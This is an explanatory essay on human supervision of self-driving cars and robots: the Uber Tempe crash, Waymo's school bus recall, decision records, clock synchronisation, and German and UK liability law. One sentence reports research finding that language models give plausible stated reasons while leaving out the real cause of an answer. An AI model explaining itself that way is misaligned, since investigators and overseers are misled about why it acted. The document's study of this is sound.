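If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car will reach them while the supervisor is still working out what has happened. The car's software could stop it in time by braking within half a second.

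Moving the supervisor abroad adds 2.7 metres to the total, while a supervisor who needs seven seconds instead of 2.7 adds 58 metres. Markey's office is right that companies should justify the delays they accept, but when a supervisor has to react to a sudden danger, the person's reaction takes up most of the time. Delay matters differently when an assistant answers a question about a moving scene. At 15 mph a cyclist covers two metres in 300 milliseconds, so a gap that looks clear on the screen may already have closed.

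At city speeds, a remote supervisor can't be relied on for emergency braking. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't design its requests for help to prevent imminent collisions. The average time from a request to an answer is "a matter of seconds", which is fast enough for a car that has stopped or can safely carry on. A supervisor has more chance to intervene with a pavement robot at 5 km/h, since it travels only about four metres in the three seconds before it starts to brake. But the robot still has to rely on its own sensors to avoid hitting a toddler who steps out one metre away.

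### The crash in Tempe

A supervisor inside the vehicle avoids the transmission delay and can see the road directly. Uber had such a supervisor in the test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US crash investigators' report, reconstructs the last few seconds before the impact from the car's data and cameras.

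Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. The car, a Volvo with Uber's driving system installed, was travelling at about 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | The operator, Rafaela Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
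| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, and then predicts that it will continue along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle, with no room left to steer around it, and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
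| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph | |

Two design decisions explain most of the software's behaviour. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it kept treating Herzberg as something that had just appeared. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

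Uber's engineers added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no alert during it. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the pause, the software still did not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also turned off Volvo's own emergency braking while its system was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's used the same frequencies.

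Vasquez had been looking down towards the bottom of the console for about a third of the time the car was moving. Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her phone throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at the time. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers later said that she was looking at a work messaging program on a company phone while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

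The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start responding. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control three seconds later. If an alert had sounded when the radar first detected Herzberg, the same reaction time would have let Vasquez stop the car with only about half a second to spare. An alert that early would also have sounded for many harmless objects beside the road. By the time the software predicted a collision, no alert could have given her three seconds. Uber's arrangement could therefore work only if the operator watched the road continuously.

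Uber had made this less likely. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and the other to record unusual events on a laptop. The company then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. Every car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving and received a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017.

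The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez, distracted by her phone, failed to monitor the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. By law, the NTSB establishes causes and does not assign blame.

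### Who took the blame

Prosecutors had declined to bring criminal charges against Uber. According to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, the company quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee, which made a crash only a matter of time.

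In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had little control over an automated system. The website of EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whether or not anyone intended this. A newspaper column reproduced in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the term to the Uber operator, the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a crashed Air France plane.

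Vasquez is a difficult example because she deserved some of the blame. She had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and probably enough time, but she had looked away for long periods during the trip. The law journal asks whether anyone in her situation could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, but an operator who had been watching would not have needed to. The term fits better if we consider where the blame stopped. Uber's managers knew that operators used their phones, removed the second person and left the cameras largely unwatched, yet no court convicted any of them or the company.

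If Vasquez had put her phone away but her mind had wandered on her 74th trip round the same route, she might still have missed Herzberg. Blaming her would then have been much less fair, although Uber would have been relying on her attention in the same way. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) argue in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* that ordinary drivers of partly automated cars are often in this position. The law expects them to supervise the system constantly, while the manufacturer decides what it can do and how much drivers know about it.

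### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best evidence is for safeguards that work when the supervisor does nothing. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its standard emergency braking turned on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a closed-course test by the British organisation Thatcham Research had similar results. A standard Volvo of the same model either missed a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it. After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second pause from its own software. The robot still needs its fallback state for slower problems that emergency braking can't solve, such as a car blocking a fire station.

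Sending questions earlier gives the supervisor more time to answer. Uber's system did this when a car was about to leave its mapped area, by sounding an alert before it disengaged. Waymo's cars can request advice even when they could confidently proceed without it. At 30 mph, a question sent ten seconds earlier reaches the supervisor 134 metres sooner. Designers should set the timing by the slowest responses that are reasonably likely, since many people take longer than the average of 2.7 seconds. Asking earlier also produces more unnecessary questions, which use up staff time and may teach supervisors to answer without looking.

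Limiting the number of robots per person prevents queues, but it doesn't guarantee that the person is paying attention. Uber already had one operator for each car in Tempe before the crash. The aircraft experiment suggests also limiting a supervisor's other duties, which Uber did after the crash by bringing back the second person. Companies also need a way to enforce limits on busy days. Zoox told Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available if necessary.

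Limits on working time vary widely. May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes of work, whereas Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks. Uber cut its limit on time in the driver's seat from ten hours to four. None of the companies has published evidence that its limit is right, though an organisation could test its limit by comparing its supervisors' error rates in the first and last hours of a shift.

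Attention monitoring could have detected plenty of inattention before the Tempe crash. About 23 minutes earlier, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The system Uber installed afterwards sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said that this system and the second operator only began to fix the problem. A camera can measure where people are looking but not whether they are thinking about the road, and drivers find ways around cruder checks. Mukherjee and colleagues cite a study of 103 interviews with Tesla users, who reported that the car's check for hands on the wheel was easy to circumvent or misunderstand.

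Practising on simulated failures addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The finding that people take over faster the second time supports this approach, at least over the short period of an experiment. Waymo trains its assistants with playbacks of real events and recertifies them every six months. May Mobility turns its assistants' mistakes into new simulations. Practice is much less effective against inattention. Uber's course included motorised dummies that crossed the road like jaywalking pedestrians, and Vasquez had passed it less than a year before the crash.

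Supervisors also need authority to stop a robot, or to stop working, without being punished. Interiano describes a policy at Aurora that forbids retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. May Mobility takes tired assistants off duty without treating it as discipline. Waymo lets its assistants log out when they are tired, but immediately decertifies them for mistakes until they complete more training. Decertification keeps unreliable assistants away from live cars, though it could discourage people from admitting errors that nobody else has noticed. Waymo measures assistants' speed as well as their accuracy, so someone who takes an extra ten seconds over a school bus may look less productive. The companies' letters describe these policies but give no figures on how often anyone has used them.

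Supervisors need a way to use their authority. Tesla's remote staff can connect to a car only when the company's software assigns them a request. If a member of the public phoned to say that a car was driving towards a flooded road, the staff would need another way to stop it.

### Telling a working supervisor from a nominal one

When a supervisor approves every proposal, the approval record looks the same whether they checked carefully and the robot is excellent or they pressed the button without looking. Tesla audits selected sessions every week and Waymo reviews samples of its assistants' work, but such audits help only a little if the robot is nearly always right, because a random sample will contain few of the errors that a supervisor is there to catch.

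A reviewer can solve this by planting errors, much as airport security services insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. The reviewer mixes recorded cases with known answers into the supervisor's normal flow of requests. Some should be proposals that look routine but are wrong. Others should be correct, because a supervisor who rejects everything would catch every error. The supervisor shouldn't be able to tell test cases from live ones, and the system must keep responses to the test cases from reaching any robot. The reviewer then measures how many errors the supervisor catches and how long each decision takes.

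A reviewer who plants more errors can estimate more precisely how often supervisors miss them. In the earlier nursing service example, nurses decide whether a medicine robot may release a late dose. The reviewer plants requests that the nurses should refuse because the patient's record shows that the next dose is due within the hour. If the nurses refuse all 60 planted requests, the reviewer can be about 95 percent confident that they would miss no more than one in 20 errors of that kind. If the reviewer plants only ten and the nurses refuse them all, the miss rate could be as high as about one in four at the same confidence level. At two planted requests a week, 60 would take 30 weeks.

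People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare, so planting many errors makes the supervisor more alert than usual and may inflate the score. The reviewer should keep planted errors infrequent and include night shifts and the last hour of the day. If supervisors become more careful because any request might be a test, the organisation will lose this benefit when it stops testing. Supervisors should know that tests happen and that a single miss will lead to practice instead of punishment.

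To test a supervisor who watches continuously, the reviewer needs a simulator or a closed course. The test should measure the total time from the first visible sign of danger until the robot has stopped. A test that measured only the time from an alarm would have correctly shown Uber that Vasquez could take over in three seconds, but that ability did not prevent Herzberg's death.

When a supervisor misses a planted error, the reviewer should give the same case to several other trained supervisors, with the same screen and time limit. If nearly all of them catch it, the first supervisor may need more practice or rest. If most of them miss it too, the organisation should change the screen, the question or the time allowed. In that case, it would be unfair to blame a supervisor who later made the same mistake with a real robot.

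## Recording who decided what

A reviewer can present a missed case to other supervisors only if the organisation has recorded what the first supervisor saw. Accident investigators need this record too, because they can't trace an outcome to anyone from a log that contains only the word "approved".

### What a record should hold

Suppose the medicine robot asks a nurse at ten o'clock whether to offer a patient's morning dose late. The nurse agrees, and the patient takes two doses too close together. A record of that decision might read:

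| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Robot and software | Unit 117, release 4.2.1 |
| Limits in force | Prescription version 7, set by Dr Amin at 18:10 yesterday: next dose at 12:00, late doses need a nurse's approval |
| What the robot sensed | 10:00:02, morning compartment still full |
| What it proposed | Offer the morning dose late |
| What the nurse saw | 10:00:05, prescription version 6: next dose at 18:00 |
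| What the nurse answered | Nurse 32, 10:06:41, "Release" |
| Whose choice took effect | The nurse's; the compartment opened at 10:06:43 |
| If nobody had answered | Compartment stays locked, second nurse gets the request at 10:15 |

The doctor had brought the next dose forward the evening before, but the nurse's screen still showed the old prescription. Releasing a dose was reasonable with the eight-hour gap on the screen, but dangerous because the next dose was actually due in two hours. If the service had kept only the limits and the answer, the nurse would look careless. Because it also kept what the screen showed, investigators can look at whoever was responsible for keeping prescriptions up to date. The release number also helps the service find other nurses with the same problem.

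The system should also record cases where nobody responds. For a timed veto, it needs to store when the notice reached the screen and when somebody opened it. If a robot blends its own commands with a person's, the record needs both commands and the weight given to each.

### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes it as storing the internal states of the robot's ethical reasoning just before an accident, so that an investigator could discover exactly why the robot decided wrongly. This design assumes that the robot has a separate component for ethical reasoning, which few working robots have.

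*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a more modest draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't affect how the robot behaves. An opening record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person, with contact details. Later records can hold sensor readings, each motor's target and actual positions, camera images, a user's commands, and a numbered decision with a reason such as "obstacle detected". When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest.

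Most of these fields are optional, so a maker could comply without storing any decisions. The draft has a field for a responsible person but none for who gave a particular command or what that person could see. The suggested recording intervals are two seconds for motors and short-range sensors and ten seconds for pictures. A pavement robot at 5 km/h would travel about 14 metres between pictures, so the record could miss a child stepping out. Each record also has a checksum, a number calculated from its contents, which would reveal accidental damage. But the method is not cryptographic, and someone who altered a record on purpose could calculate a new checksum.

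IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, grades a robot's transparency separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5. At level 3 for users, a person can ask the robot why it just did something, and at level 4 they can ask what it would do in an imagined situation.

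A hospital could learn from these grades that a robot is transparent to investigators but not to patients. But the standard lets the people who specify the robot choose the level, and it doesn't prescribe a common data format. A high grade is a reason to expect a good record, but an investigator would still have to check whether it includes what the nurse's screen showed.

### What automated cars must store

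In June 2026 a UN forum adopted Regulation 185 on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Vehicles under the new rules must carry a data storage system that makes safety-relevant data available for oversight (UN News, 2026). The UN group's original aim, quoted in a presentation by Doherty (2021), was to establish the cause of any crash and the status of the driver and the driving system. The group later gave priority to monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control. Its parent committee agreed that others could use the data to settle liability, but that this was not the main purpose (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

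GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes storing both a log of timed events, such as the system switching on or entering a fallback, and a denser recording of the car's motion and sensors around a trigger such as a collision. A proposed amendment on GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it.

This design works better for crashes than for bad decisions that hurt nobody. A car that drives past a school bus without touching anyone may not set off a trigger. Even if it did, the 14 seconds of images could miss a question the car sent to a remote assistant earlier. A meeting summary on GlobalAutoRegs shows that the UN group still listed remote assistance as unresolved in 2026.

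The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles require the car to log each request to a remote operator and each input that comes back, with the date, position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. They don't require it to log the operator's identity or what was on the operator's screen. A footnote recommends enough memory for 2,500 entries to cover six months, or about 14 a day. A robotaxi that ran 16 hours a day and requested help once an hour would produce 32 entries a day from requests and answers alone, and would fill that memory in 11 weeks.

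CLEPA, the European car-parts suppliers' association, objects in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that requiring non-essential data would needlessly increase the cost of cloud storage. The objection is fair for hours of uneventful video, but the fields in the nurse's record are only a few lines of text and a picture of a screen.

### The school bus on East Oltorf Street

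The Waymo car that passed a stopped school bus in Austin was acting on a remote assistant's answer, but the company's trouble with school buses began months earlier. Waymo described how it began in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA. Its cars had long had features to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were blocking it and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

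Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November. On 2 December the company's Safety Board decided to issue a formal recall. By then Waymo knew of 12 police citations related to the fault. Texas authorities had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but it declined because it believed the correction was enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

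According to the NTSB, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the oncoming bus, at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. Three cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent a query to an assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether the bus had active signals. Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo car's right before the assistant answered "No". When the Waymo car drove on, the car behind followed it past the bus.

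The August fault alone doesn't explain this, because the car stopped, sent a query to the assistant and left only after receiving an answer. The NTSB's preliminary account leaves out what the assistant saw, how long the answer took and which software release the car was running. When the investigation opened, the safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that he expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

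The outcome leads to at least these people:

| Person or team | Their part | What an inquiry still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant in Novi | Answered "No" | The pictures on the screen, their age and the time taken |
| Designers of the assistants' screen | Let a single answer settle the question | Results of tests with school buses |
| Trainers and reviewers | Prepared the assistant for such questions | The assistant's training and earlier errors |
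| Engineers of the driving software | Made the car ask, and let it go on a "No" | What the car's own cameras had detected |
| Field Safety Committee | Approved the November correction | Evidence that it covered buses the car was unsure about |
| Safety Board | Reviewed the problem and ordered the recall | What it knew about errors by assistants |
| Whoever refused to suspend service | Kept cars running in school districts | Their reasons, and who else agreed |

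The public documents name Matthew Schwall, then Waymo's director of safety and incident management, but not the assistant. NHTSA addressed its questions to Schwall, so he is one of the people who have to explain the company's conduct, which does not mean he is to blame for it. Education Week (2026) reports that police in Austin and Atlanta cited the company for passing buses.

If the screen clearly showed flashing lights, the assistant made a bad mistake. But the assistant probably had seconds to decide, while the committee and the board had weeks and already knew that the cars were passing school buses. The case against the organisation is therefore stronger by St Amant and colleagues' criteria of foresight and alternatives. Later events strengthen it further, because they form a pattern that one inattentive assistant could not account for. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving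 a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB is also examining an Austin incident from 25 March. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked, and that NHTSA said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo finished the correction.

### Testing whether cars ignore dangerous advice

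The companies made different promises in the replies quoted by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality", while Waymo wrote that its system "can also reject" an assistant's suggestions. The Austin incident shows that Zoox's claim does not hold for all robotaxis, although the car was not one of Zoox's. The incident is consistent with Waymo's statement, because a car that can reject advice may still accept bad advice.

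With a good record, engineers could run a better test by replaying the stored sensor data through the same software three times, with the answer "No", the answer "Yes" and no answer. If the car left only after "No", the assistant's answer caused it to leave. If it left in all three runs, the answer had no effect and the assistant should not take the blame for the result.

Reviewers could test the claim across a fleet by collecting every answer they later judged dangerous and counting how many the cars had refused. If the cars refused 180 out of 200, they would have acted on 20. A company could publish those two numbers without revealing how its software works, but Markey's report contains no such figures.

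NHTSA has asked for much of the necessary evidence. Its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent a month before the Austin incident, asked for the software version, the time of each request for help, and at least 30 seconds of video before and after each violation. It also asked for all video of the remote assistance and a display of the car's planned path beside the paths it predicted for others. In a later case, in which a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, the agency also asked for the remote assistant's location and any delay in the link, according to the questions reprinted in Waymo's reply.

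### When the robot learned the behaviour

A programmed rule has an author and a date. If a delivery robot crosses roads too late because somebody typed 4 seconds instead of 14, the company's files should show who typed it and who approved it. But a learned behaviour depends on millions of numbers that nobody chose individually, so investigators have to trace it back through software updates, training data and the people who demonstrated the task.

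The update is usually the easiest part to identify, because engineers can run a stored scene through successive releases until they find the first one that produces the fault. In its recall filing, Waymo traced the 2025 fault to the August release, but didn't describe its method or say whether training data played any part. The fault came from an old feature interacting with a new prediction method. Two teams could each have tested their part properly, so an inquiry should also ask who tested the two together.

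Tracing a learned habit back to the people who taught it is harder. Suppose a delivery robot learned to cross roads from 10,000 demonstrations by 20 teleoperators, and it now pulls out in front of cyclists. Engineers could remove one demonstration, retrain the robot and see whether the habit disappears. Testing every demonstration this way would take 10,000 training runs, and the habit might survive all of them because many demonstrations had taught it. Leaving out one teleoperator at a time takes only 20 runs, and might show that the habit disappears when operator 7's crossings are removed.

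Some methods take less computation than retraining. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted influence functions, a statistical tool, to estimate how a trained model would change without a given training example. Christopher Agia and colleagues used a version of it in 2025 to rank robot demonstrations by their effect on success. These estimates can be unreliable for large neural networks, so they are better for choosing which retraining runs to try than for proving whose demonstrations caused a robot's bad behavior.

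Even a correct result would not make operator 7 responsible. The operator may have been clearing a junction for an ambulance, as instructed, and someone else may have mixed those recordings with ordinary trips. The company should therefore store, with each batch of demonstrations, who gave them, what instructions that person had and who chose to include the batch. Nobody can work these facts out from the trained network.

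A robot that learns while it works may have changed by the time anyone investigates, so its operator has to keep copies of the model, or enough of its inputs to rebuild it. Matthias's imagined Mars vehicle would have left a fairly good record, since an investigator could have searched its stored images for the ones that made a hole seem safe.

Even when a robot explains its decision in words, the explanation may omit the real cause. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could give plausible written reasons for an answer while leaving out the cue that had changed it. An investigator should treat a robot's stated reason as a lead and check it by replaying the scene without the factor the robot cited.

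Collecting more data does not guarantee a fix either. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said it had gathered data on bus light patterns with the school district. In an article in the Oregon Legislature's files, an official describes providing seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. The cars then committed "another two or three violations".

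### Clocks that disagree

Whether a supervisor contributed to the harm can depend on the order of events. According to the NTSB, after the Waymo car hit the student in Santa Monica, a Waymo assistant called the emergency services and guided the car to the kerb. If a log recorded only that an assistant had guided the car that morning, the assistant would unfairly come under suspicion.

The sample log in the draft standard by Winfield and colleagues has a timing error. A user's "Halt" and later "Run" have the same timestamp, although the order of the records shows that "Run" came more than ten seconds later. This is probably a copying mistake, but an investigator who sorted such a log by time could not tell whether the user had stopped the robot before or after starting it.

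The risk grows when the robot and the supervisor's computer use separate clocks. Suppose an assistant correctly says at 7:55:10 that a bus has no active signals, and the stop arms come out one second later. If the car's clock is two seconds behind the assistant's, the car will record the stop arms at 7:55:09, and the assistant's answer will look wrong. The EU rules allow an error of one second either way, so two compliant clocks could differ by two seconds.

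Engineers can correct for this if both machines record when each message left and arrived. Let the car send a question at T1 on its own clock and the assistant's computer receive it at T2 on its clock. The computer sends the answer at T3, and the car receives it at T4. The assistant's clock is then ahead of the car's by about

offset = ((T2 − T1) + (T3 − T4)) / 2

With T1 = 10.00, T2 = 11.65, T3 = 19.65 and T4 = 18.30 seconds, the offset is (1.65 + 1.35) / 2 = 1.5 seconds. The formula assumes that messages take the same time in both directions. With Motional's delays of 300 milliseconds one way and 80 the other, the result would be off by 0.11 seconds, which would rarely matter for a question about a school bus.

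### Records in the company's hands

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise had video of all of this and met regulators the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had planned to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging, which the staff did not mention. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in 2024 the company admitted giving federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging.

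Regulators needed their own copy of the recording. Protection against tampering would not have helped, because nobody needed to alter it. The EU rules partly address this by requiring that the data in a car be readable through a standard port, but the record of what the assistant's screen showed and how the assistant answered is normally on the company's servers. An operating organisation could send an outside body a copy of the decision record soon after each serious incident, before its managers have agreed on an account of what happened.

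Records made by others are a useful check. The Austin bus had several outside cameras, including some that film drivers who ignore its stop arms. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, the agency opened its school bus inquiry because of a media report. The report concerned a Waymo car in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, the date of the first event in Waymo's own chronology.

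Outsiders can't tell from video how often a company's staff help its cars, and all seven companies withheld that figure from Senator Markey. Without it, even an honest account of every error is hard to interpret. Fifty wrong answers about school buses in a year would be an error rate of 1 in 100 if assistants had answered 5,000 such questions, but 1 in 10,000 if they had answered 500,000. So NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

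### Privacy

A record detailed enough to clear a supervisor of blame can also be used to monitor them. Answer times would show whether the Novi assistant had long enough to look, but a manager could also use them to rank staff by speed. A robot's cameras also film people who never agreed to it, and a medicine robot's log effectively reveals its patient's diagnosis.

Some rules protect privacy by removing information. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026) describes a UN crash-recorder rule that excludes the vehicle's identity and location, information about users, and the date and time. The EU strips the date and identity from the driving-system data it attaches to crash-recorder files, though the car's separate log keeps the date and position. Anonymous files are enough for studying why cars crash, but an investigator with only such a file could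 not match it to an assistant's answer in another company system.

The operating organisation can limit access instead. Its logs could identify supervisors by number, as the nurse's record does, while an office outside their line of management keeps the list of names and opens it only for an investigation. The organisation could delete routine video after a few weeks unless someone reports an incident. Supervisors should also be able to see the record, since it may be the only evidence that the screen was wrong.

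## Naming the person or company that answers

The nursing service's log records that nurse 32 released a dose too early because the screen showed an old prescription. The patient's family can learn from the log what happened, but not whom they can sue, who might be prosecuted or who owes them an explanation. Legal systems settle these questions differently. Germany requires a person to supervise a driverless car and gives that person legal duties, while the UK holds a company responsible for how the car drives. EU product law deals mostly with manufacturers, and American law often leaves juries to divide the fault afterwards.

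### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021 Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas if each has a technical supervisor. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), the country's much-amended road traffic act, requires the supervisor to be a natural person, not a company. The supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off and approve its manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch it constantly.

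Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane, and the car can pass it only by crossing a solid line, which would break a traffic rule. The act requires the car to enter a safe state, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The car must signal early enough to give the supervisor time to decide. The supervisor must approve the proposal if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre instead, the car must check it and must not carry it out if it would put people at risk.

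American robotaxi companies told Senator Markey that their cars ignore dangerous advice. In Germany, a robotaxi must be able to do this to be approved, and its maker must formally declare that it can. If a German car followed a supervisor's order and hit a cyclist in plain view, the maker would have to explain why it had declared that the car could ignore such orders.

These rules give supervisors much of what they need to have a fair chance of foreseeing and avoiding harm, including training that the maker must offer. A supervisor who received too little data or time would also have a good defence, because an injured person has to prove that the supervisor was negligent. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, points out in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that ordinary drivers are in a weaker position, because the law presumes they were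 at fault unless they prove otherwise.

The vehicle's keeper, normally the person or firm that runs it at their own expense, must pay for deaths, injuries and damage even if nobody did anything wrong, so most victims will not need to prove anything about the supervisor. The main exception is force majeure, which doesn't usually include a fault in the car's automation. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper's no-fault liability is limited to €10 million for all the deaths and injuries in one event and €2 million for property, twice the limits for ordinary cars.

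The keeper must also store data whenever the supervisor intervenes, including commands sent to the car, the transmission delay and the software version. People with a legal claim can demand the data they need for it, and the authorities can obtain the supervisor's name and qualifications. That fills a gap in the EU's logging rules, which don't require logs to identify the operator. But the German list doesn't mention a picture of the supervisor's screen, so an investigator might know who approved a manoeuvre but not what that person saw.

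Under the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, someone injured by a slow robot may be worse off if a human had taken control of it. The keeper's no-fault liability doesn't cover vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h, unless they are autonomous vehicles operating autonomously at the time. Suppose a slow delivery robot of that kind reaches police tape and a person takes over the steering, as in Hollywood. If the robot then runs over somebody's foot, it seems from the act's wording that the keeper no longer has to pay automatically, and the victim would have to prove that someone was careless.

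Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry's association, proposes changing the rule that only a human can be the supervisor. A company could then hold the post, with clearly assigned roles inside it. Bitkom argues that this would make it more practical to divide the work and run larger fleets. Several people do have to share the job over a day's shifts, but a company could fill the post on paper without any employee realising that they would have to answer for the car. The programmers and commanders in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's imagined example create a responsibility gap in the same way.

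### Steering from a distance

Germany's separate rules for people who steer a vehicle remotely took effect on 1 December 2025. *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, from heise online, reports that a Berlin car-sharing service planned to use remote driving to deliver rental cars to customers' doors.

Germany's ordinance on remotely driven vehicles, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), treats a remote driver as the legal driver whenever they are steering or should be. The vehicle's keeper must employ remote drivers directly, and they must work from within Germany. They must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years without a break, and be trained in transmission delay, workload and situational awareness. The law firm CMS explains in *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht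 teleoperiertes Fahren* that the business running the system counts as the keeper and is therefore liable regardless of fault.

The remote driver therefore has to disprove fault, while somebody else has to prove the technical supervisor's fault. This makes sense, because a person who steers has more control than one who approves a proposal. The distinction could be hard to apply to Waymo's tool for stranded cars, which lets staff prompt a car to creep forward at fixed steering angles. If staff used it in Germany, they could count as either specifying a manoeuvre or driving, and that would decide whether they had to disprove fault or somebody else had to prove it.

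### The company behind the car in the UK

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires every authorised self-driving vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company that is responsible for how the vehicle drives and is listed on a public register. A vehicle that can travel without anyone in charge inside also needs a licensed operator to oversee it, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

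Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the "user-in-charge" is a person who sits in the car and could take control but isn't controlling it. While the self-driving feature is on, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. The protection can continue after they take over. If the car hands over control while it is in the wrong lane, the new driver isn't guilty of an offence for being there, unless their own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver. The Act does not protect someone who is drunk or has no licence, because a driver's condition and qualifications are not part of how the car drives.

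German law treats the person in the driver's seat of a conditionally automated car as its driver even while the system steers. That driver may look away from the road but has to take over at once if the car signals for it, or if the system obviously can no longer handle the driving. A driver who was properly looking away can use this permission as a defence, which a British user-in-charge would not need, at least for the driving itself.

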